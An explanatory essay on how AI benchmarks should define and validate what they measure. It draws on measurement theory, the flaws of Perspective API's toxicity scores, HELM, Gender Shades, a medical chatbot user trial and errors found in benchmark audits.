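Raji and colleagues don't think a larger benchmark would help. They argue that early benchmarks for speech recognition and translation were useful because they tested the task people wanted a computer to do, so people could judge whether a score was good enough for that use. They quote Kiri Wagstaff's point that a botanist may be happy with a program that identifies 80% of irises correctly, while someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom may need one that is right at least 99% of the time. Neither person could use an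 average of the two scores to judge whether a program was accurate enough for their purpose.

Museums usually have a written collection policy that sets out which subjects, places and periods they collect and what they turn away. A museum of local history in Leeds can fairly refuse an Egyptian coin because it never claimed to cover Egypt. The makers of the general-knowledge quiz could write a similar policy, limiting it to facts that American schools teach, split equally among science, history, geography and the arts, and excluding any question whose answer depends on where a person went to school. That would rule out the continents question before anyone knew which system it favoured. The choice of topics would still involve value judgements, but readers could see them and object.

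### From a broad concept to a measurement

A policy like this works for school facts, but many benchmarks claim to measure something much vaguer. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a procedure from social scientists, who have spent more than fifty years measuring disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology. It has four levels. Suppose a newspaper wants to know which of two chatbots writes fewer toxic replies to its readers:

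1. The **background concept** is everything people mean by the word. For toxicity this includes threats, slurs, insults, swearing and sneering.
2. The **systematised concept** is an explicit definition that links the idea to things people can observe. After talking to readers and moderators, the newspaper decides that a reply is toxic if it insults the reader or compares a social group to animals, objects or a disease. Swearing at nobody in particular doesn't count.
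3. The **measurement instruments** are the practical means of applying the definition. The newspaper writes guidelines with examples, trains three annotators and shows them each reply with the conversation before it. A reply counts as toxic if at least two of them call it toxic.
4. The **measurements** are the results. The annotators read 1,000 replies from each chatbot, drawn at random from a month of conversations.

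| | Insults or demeaning comparisons | Swearing only | Toxic by the newspaper's definition | Toxic if swearing counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 replies | 10 replies | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Chatbot B | 15 replies | 60 replies | 1.5% | 7.5% |

Chatbot B wins by the newspaper's definition but loses if swearing counts as toxic. A subscriber who knows nothing about machine learning can have a view on whether it should count, but could hardly find that decision in the code of a program that scores replies. According to Wallach and colleagues, a main benefit of writing the definition down separately is that people outside the field can debate what to measure, while specialists debate whether the instruments measure it.

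They think AI researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for example, gave a general definition of a stereotype but left crowdworkers to rely on their own understanding of the term, including whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Developers also use the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath as evidence of "mathematical reasoning", although MATH was designed to test problem-solving and FrontierMath was designed with contributions to mathematical research in mind.

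A clear definition can still be a bad one, and the instruments may not follow it. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence to look for:

| Kind of validity | What the newspaper could check |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and guidelines look sensible to a moderator? |
| Content | Does the definition miss anything important, such as slurs, and do the guidelines match it? |
| Convergent | Do the scores resemble those from another method that people have already validated? |
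| Discriminant | Do they differ from scores for something else, such as sadness? |
| Hypothesis | Do they confirm what is already known, such as that toxic replies attract complaints? |
| Predictive | Do they predict something outside the test, such as whether the reader's question mentioned a social group? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when the newspaper acts on the scores? |

Outsiders are most useful in the content check. Disabled readers might point out that the definition misses replies that call them "inspirational". The last check can reveal that if the newspaper blocks everything that scores as toxic, it may also block a helpful answer to someone who asks how to deal with an insult. No rule determines how much evidence is enough, though Wallach and colleagues want more when the stakes are higher.

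### How Perspective API measured toxicity

The newspaper could have avoided this work by using Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that Sap and colleagues tested. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it for free since 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 241 papers that used or studied it and found problems at every level.

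Jigsaw's published definition describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. It is doubtful that such comments generally make people leave. In an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from social media feeds caused users to spend less time on them, so some of the removed posts had apparently been keeping people's attention.

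The labels did not follow the definition, because the instructions let annotators call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude remark that would drive nobody away could still count. The program also scored each text without the surrounding conversation and processed only the first 501 characters. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

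Users also had trouble interpreting the scores. Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real discussion. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the comment is a known amount worse than one scored 0.6. Researchers chose their own cutoffs for turning the scores into yes-or-no labels, and often didn't report those cutoffs.

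Jigsaw also retrained the program without letting users keep using an older version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them offensively, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models on HELM's toxicity test.

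Hartmann and colleagues also note that Jigsaw published more about its failures than its competitors did, so the long list of known faults doesn't prove that Perspective was worse than the alternatives. They add that Perspective detected hate speech badly in realistic tests, but better than academic models did.

### What 445 benchmarks had in common

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers justify the link between their test and the construct it is meant to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445.

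Only 53% of the 445 papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. About a third compared models with people. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used a complete real-world task, such as writing a working database query. In 61% of cases, the construct combined several abilities, which makes a single score hard to interpret.

The percentages are approximate. One main reviewer coded each paper, and on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, the two agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some that appear in product announcements.

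Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the construct, state what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately;
- keep other skills, such as following a fussy answer format, from affecting the score;
- choose items that represent the whole task;
- explain the weaknesses of any older dataset that supplied the items;
- check whether models saw the items in training, and hold some items back;
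- report sample sizes and uncertainty;
- examine the errors that models make;
- justify the choice of task and metric for this construct.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its makers defined the task clearly and wrote new items. They also noticed that a model might fail because of bad arithmetic rather than bad reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build this into the benchmark by letting a model answer with an expression such as 48 / 2 + 48, which a program would then calculate. Models did clearly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had seen the old ones in training, so Bean and colleagues would also keep some problems secret. They judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics problems. People who treat it as a test of logical reasoning need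 a further argument.

### HELM's stated priorities

HELM, a set of language-model tests, is the most thorough attempt to build a benchmark in this open way. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first mapped what people might want to test. The map paired scenarios, each made up of a task, a kind of text and a language, with qualities that a model should have. They then chose part of the map to test and gave their reasons, which included covering different varieties of English, favouring tasks that matter directly to users, and keeping the engineering manageable.

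The core of HELM had 16 scenarios and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations. Testing several qualities on the same task can expose weaknesses that an accuracy score doesn't show. One model answered 72.6% of questions about stories correctly, the third-best result, but only 38.9% when the researchers took account of changes to the text such as typing errors.

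Liang and colleagues also devoted a chapter to what HELM lacked. The benchmark covered only English, had no medical, financial, educational or customer-service texts, and gave no results by age, social class or caste. The team had not established that its measures of social bias were valid. They pointed out that influential benchmarks tend to come from rich institutions like their own, Stanford University.

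*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls HELM far ahead of standard practice and praises its uniform conditions and its publication of results for every item. But it concludes that HELM still doesn't robustly evaluate what models can do or their risks. For example, HELM had only one dataset for sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). Admitting such gaps doesn't fill them, but it makes them harder for others to deny.

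### Four other families of assessment

For questions too broad for a narrow benchmark, Raji and colleagues recommend four families of methods. They also note that the word "benchmark" comes from the marks surveyors cut into buildings to show where to rest their instruments. The surveyors' aim was to map the land, not to compete with each other.

**Test suites, audits and adversarial tests** deliberately cover particular types of item, which may be rare in an ordinary dataset. If one sentence in a thousand contains a double negative, a random test of 1,000 sentences will contain about one, and a system that fails on it loses 0.1 percentage points. The makers of a test suite would write 50 such sentences. An auditor might instead include equal numbers of people from different groups, and an adversarial tester looks for pairs of nearly identical items where the system gets one right and the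 other wrong.

**Analysis of outputs** means studying the answers themselves. A translation program that turns "Do not take this with alcohol" into "Take this with alcohol" drops only two words but reverses the meaning. The usual automatic scores are a poor measure of how serious such an error is, while a person who reads the translation can see it at once. Researchers can also report results separately for each group, or change only the group mentioned in a question and see whether the answer changes.

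**Ablation** means removing one part of a system at a time. If a chatbot scores 71% on the quiz with web search and 50% without it, search contributed 21 points. Researchers can also remove parts of the training data or the test items, as when they withhold the questions to look for hidden cues. Outsiders can rarely do this to a commercial model because they lack access to its parts.

**Properties other than outputs** include energy and memory use, and whether a system stays stable when its training data change. A clinic with a poor internet connection may prefer a slightly less accurate model that runs on its own computer, but it couldn't identify that model from accuracy scores alone.

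Results like these seldom produce a ranking. Raji and colleagues see that as an advantage, because a developer who knows why a system fails can improve it. Without a ranking, though, a buyer may find it harder to choose among ten systems.

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind is Gender Shades (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that analyse faces. They used a test set balanced between groups and compared results for each combination of gender and skin type, which they classified on the dermatological Fitzpatrick scale. As Raji and colleagues recount, error rates were highest for women with darker skin, a disparity that was not visible in the overall figures.

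Some invented numbers show why the combinations matter. Suppose a system makes these errors on 1,000 faces:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 4 of 400 (1%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 19 of 700 (2.7%) |
| Darker skin | 10 of 200 (5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 300 (13.3%) |
| All | 14 of 600 (2.3%) | 45 of 400 (11.3%) | 59 of 1,000 (5.9%) |

A developer could truthfully advertise 94% accuracy. Separate error rates for women and for people with darker skin would show a problem, but both would be far below the 30% error rate for women with darker skin. If all four groups were the same size, the same system's overall error rate would rise from 5.9% to 10.3%.

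In 2019 Raji and Buolamwini followed this with *Actionable Auditing*, which studied what happens when auditors publicly name the companies behind biased results. That question hardly arises for datasheets, because a dataset's own makers write them and can leave them vague. Naming a company gives it a reason to fix the fault an audit found, but perhaps only that fault, so auditors need to return with different tests.

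### When a benchmark and its users disagree

Audits like Gender Shades still test a system on its own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happened when people used chatbots for medical advice. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to act as though they were facing the scenarios at home. They assigned each person at random to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they liked. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they knew.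 Each group supplied 600 responses.

The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but much of this ability was lost in conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 35% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 35% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 35% |

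People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, while people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

To find out why, the team read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important details. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model suggested the right condition, it usually suggested wrong ones too, and users had no good way to tell which was right.

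The team also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded, and across the scenarios the models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' success rates. When a language model played the patient instead, the simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

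These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were not ill and might have taken more care if they had been. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether today's chatbots help patients, but much stronger evidence that medical knowledge and usefulness to a patient are different constructs. MedQA may be a good test of medical knowledge, and an honest statement of its scope would be limited to that.

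### Whether people respect a stated scope

Stating a scope doesn't ensure that people keep to it. Jigsaw published its definition of toxicity, yet Hartmann and colleagues found papers that used Jigsaw's toxicity scores to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the difference. When other researchers compared the scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, the highest F1 score at any cutoff was 0.33 out of a possible 1.

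Disclosing a weakness doesn't remove it either. Liang and colleagues wrote that they were using Perspective despite its known flaws, and their toxicity ranking still changed when Jigsaw retrained Perspective. Branford and Kraft note that growing awareness of benchmarks' limits doesn't seem to have reduced reliance on them. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, a practice that a collection policy does not prevent.

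People can also dispute a benchmark's values once they are stated. Someone who cares about hospitals may think HELM's priorities were wrong, and someone from a group left out of the newspaper's definition of toxicity may feel that the newspaper has ignored them. Stating the values is meant to allow such disputes, which are better than arguments in which nobody can tell what the makers decided. But a critic who can read the definition may still have no power to change it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want affected communities to help define toxicity, and want the published scores to preserve their disagreements. Branford and Kraft would go further, with local, regularly repeated evaluations in which the people concerned can contest the criteria.

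Branford and Kraft are sceptical of one popular form of participation, in which anyone can compare two models' answers on a site such as Chatbot Arena and vote for the better one. They cite critics who object to calling this democratic, because voters can't discuss or change the terms and companies use the votes to improve their own products.

### The cost of narrow tests

Nobody can compare systems if every team tests a different narrow task, which was roughly the situation before HELM. Liang and colleagues found that earlier work had tested each model on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The papers that introduced two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, used no dataset in common. HELM raised the average to 96% and gave every model the same instructions.

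HELM shows that narrow tests can be used to compare models, provided that somebody runs every test on every model. The results are hard to use, however, because each model gets up to 98 core figures, which Liang and colleagues admit could overwhelm a reader. They don't believe any single way of combining the figures could suit everyone's values, but they also say single numbers are useful, as GDP is despite its flaws. HELM's leaderboard still ended up ranking the models, so it has the problems of treating tasks as voters.

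Raji and colleagues may also be too strict in rejecting tests of general ability. Given the similar rankings that Desai and colleagues found, a broad average probably measures something that many tasks have in common, even if that is partly model size. It's a poor basis for choosing a medical adviser, but it's an easy and often adequate way to make a first guess about which five systems deserve a closer look.

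### Mistakes in audits

The other assessments also take time, people and money. The medical trial needed seven doctors and 1,298 participants to cover ten scenarios, and the models it tested were nearly two years old when it was published. Running HELM on 30 models cost $38,001 in fees and took about 19,500 GPU hours, but adding another model requires no new volunteers. Wallach and colleagues hear similar complaints about their proposal. They reply that the extra work will be light for teams that already think about their assumptions, but accept that changing the field's habits will take a lot of effort.

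Audits also involve choices and can go wrong without anyone noticing. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined five safety benchmarks with two small models and kept a record of their own mistakes. Their method was to make small edits to test items and see whether the score changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. Several things went wrong:

- One type of edit never reached the part of the program that scored the models on two benchmarks. The scores could not have changed, so the benchmarks would have looked reassuringly stable.
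- A program that picked out the answers from one model's text could read only 44% of them, and marked the rest wrong.
- One model scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs, which looked like excellent fairness. In fact the code treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the model had preferred the stereotype almost every time.
- A repair to one fault introduced another, which the team found only by inspecting the probabilities behind the scores.

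Some results were ambiguous even when the code worked. One model's BBQ answers didn't change when the researchers swapped the groups in the questions, which could mean that the model was fair or that the test had failed. The model was right only 34% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three options, so it may not have been able to do the task.

Li and colleagues conclude that auditors should publish a log of every error they find, including the wrong number and how much it changed after correction. Their audit is a single case with ten model-benchmark pairs, so it can't show how common such errors are. It does show that an audit can be wrong, and that anyone who relies on one needs a way to check it.

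### Checking one method against another

The argument for using several methods is that one may catch a fault that another misses. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run but easy to overinterpret, audits are good at finding the failures their designers had in mind, and trials with users are realistic but slow. Suppose a benchmark and an audit each miss a certain kind of fault 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If their mistakes share a cause, such as labels from the same source, that figure could be as high as 30%. The second method would then catch none of the faults the first missed, but it would still make people more confident in the results.

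Developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and other researchers used it to grade the resulting models. It tended to flag African American English and harmless remarks about being gay, so filtering with it removed a disproportionate amount of such text. Testing the models with Perspective couldn't reveal the loss, because the test contained the same error. Many agreeing scores from one program are therefore weaker evidence than two from unrelated methods. For this reason, Hartmann and colleagues want measuring tools to be independent of the systems they measure.

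When independent methods disagree, evaluators need to find out why. In the medical trial, the MedQA scores conflicted with the users' results, and the conversations showed where information had been lost. Methods can also disagree without either being wrong. A hospital that plans to offer a chatbot to patients should give the trial far more weight than the exam questions, while a company that sells revision software to medical students could reasonably do the opposite.
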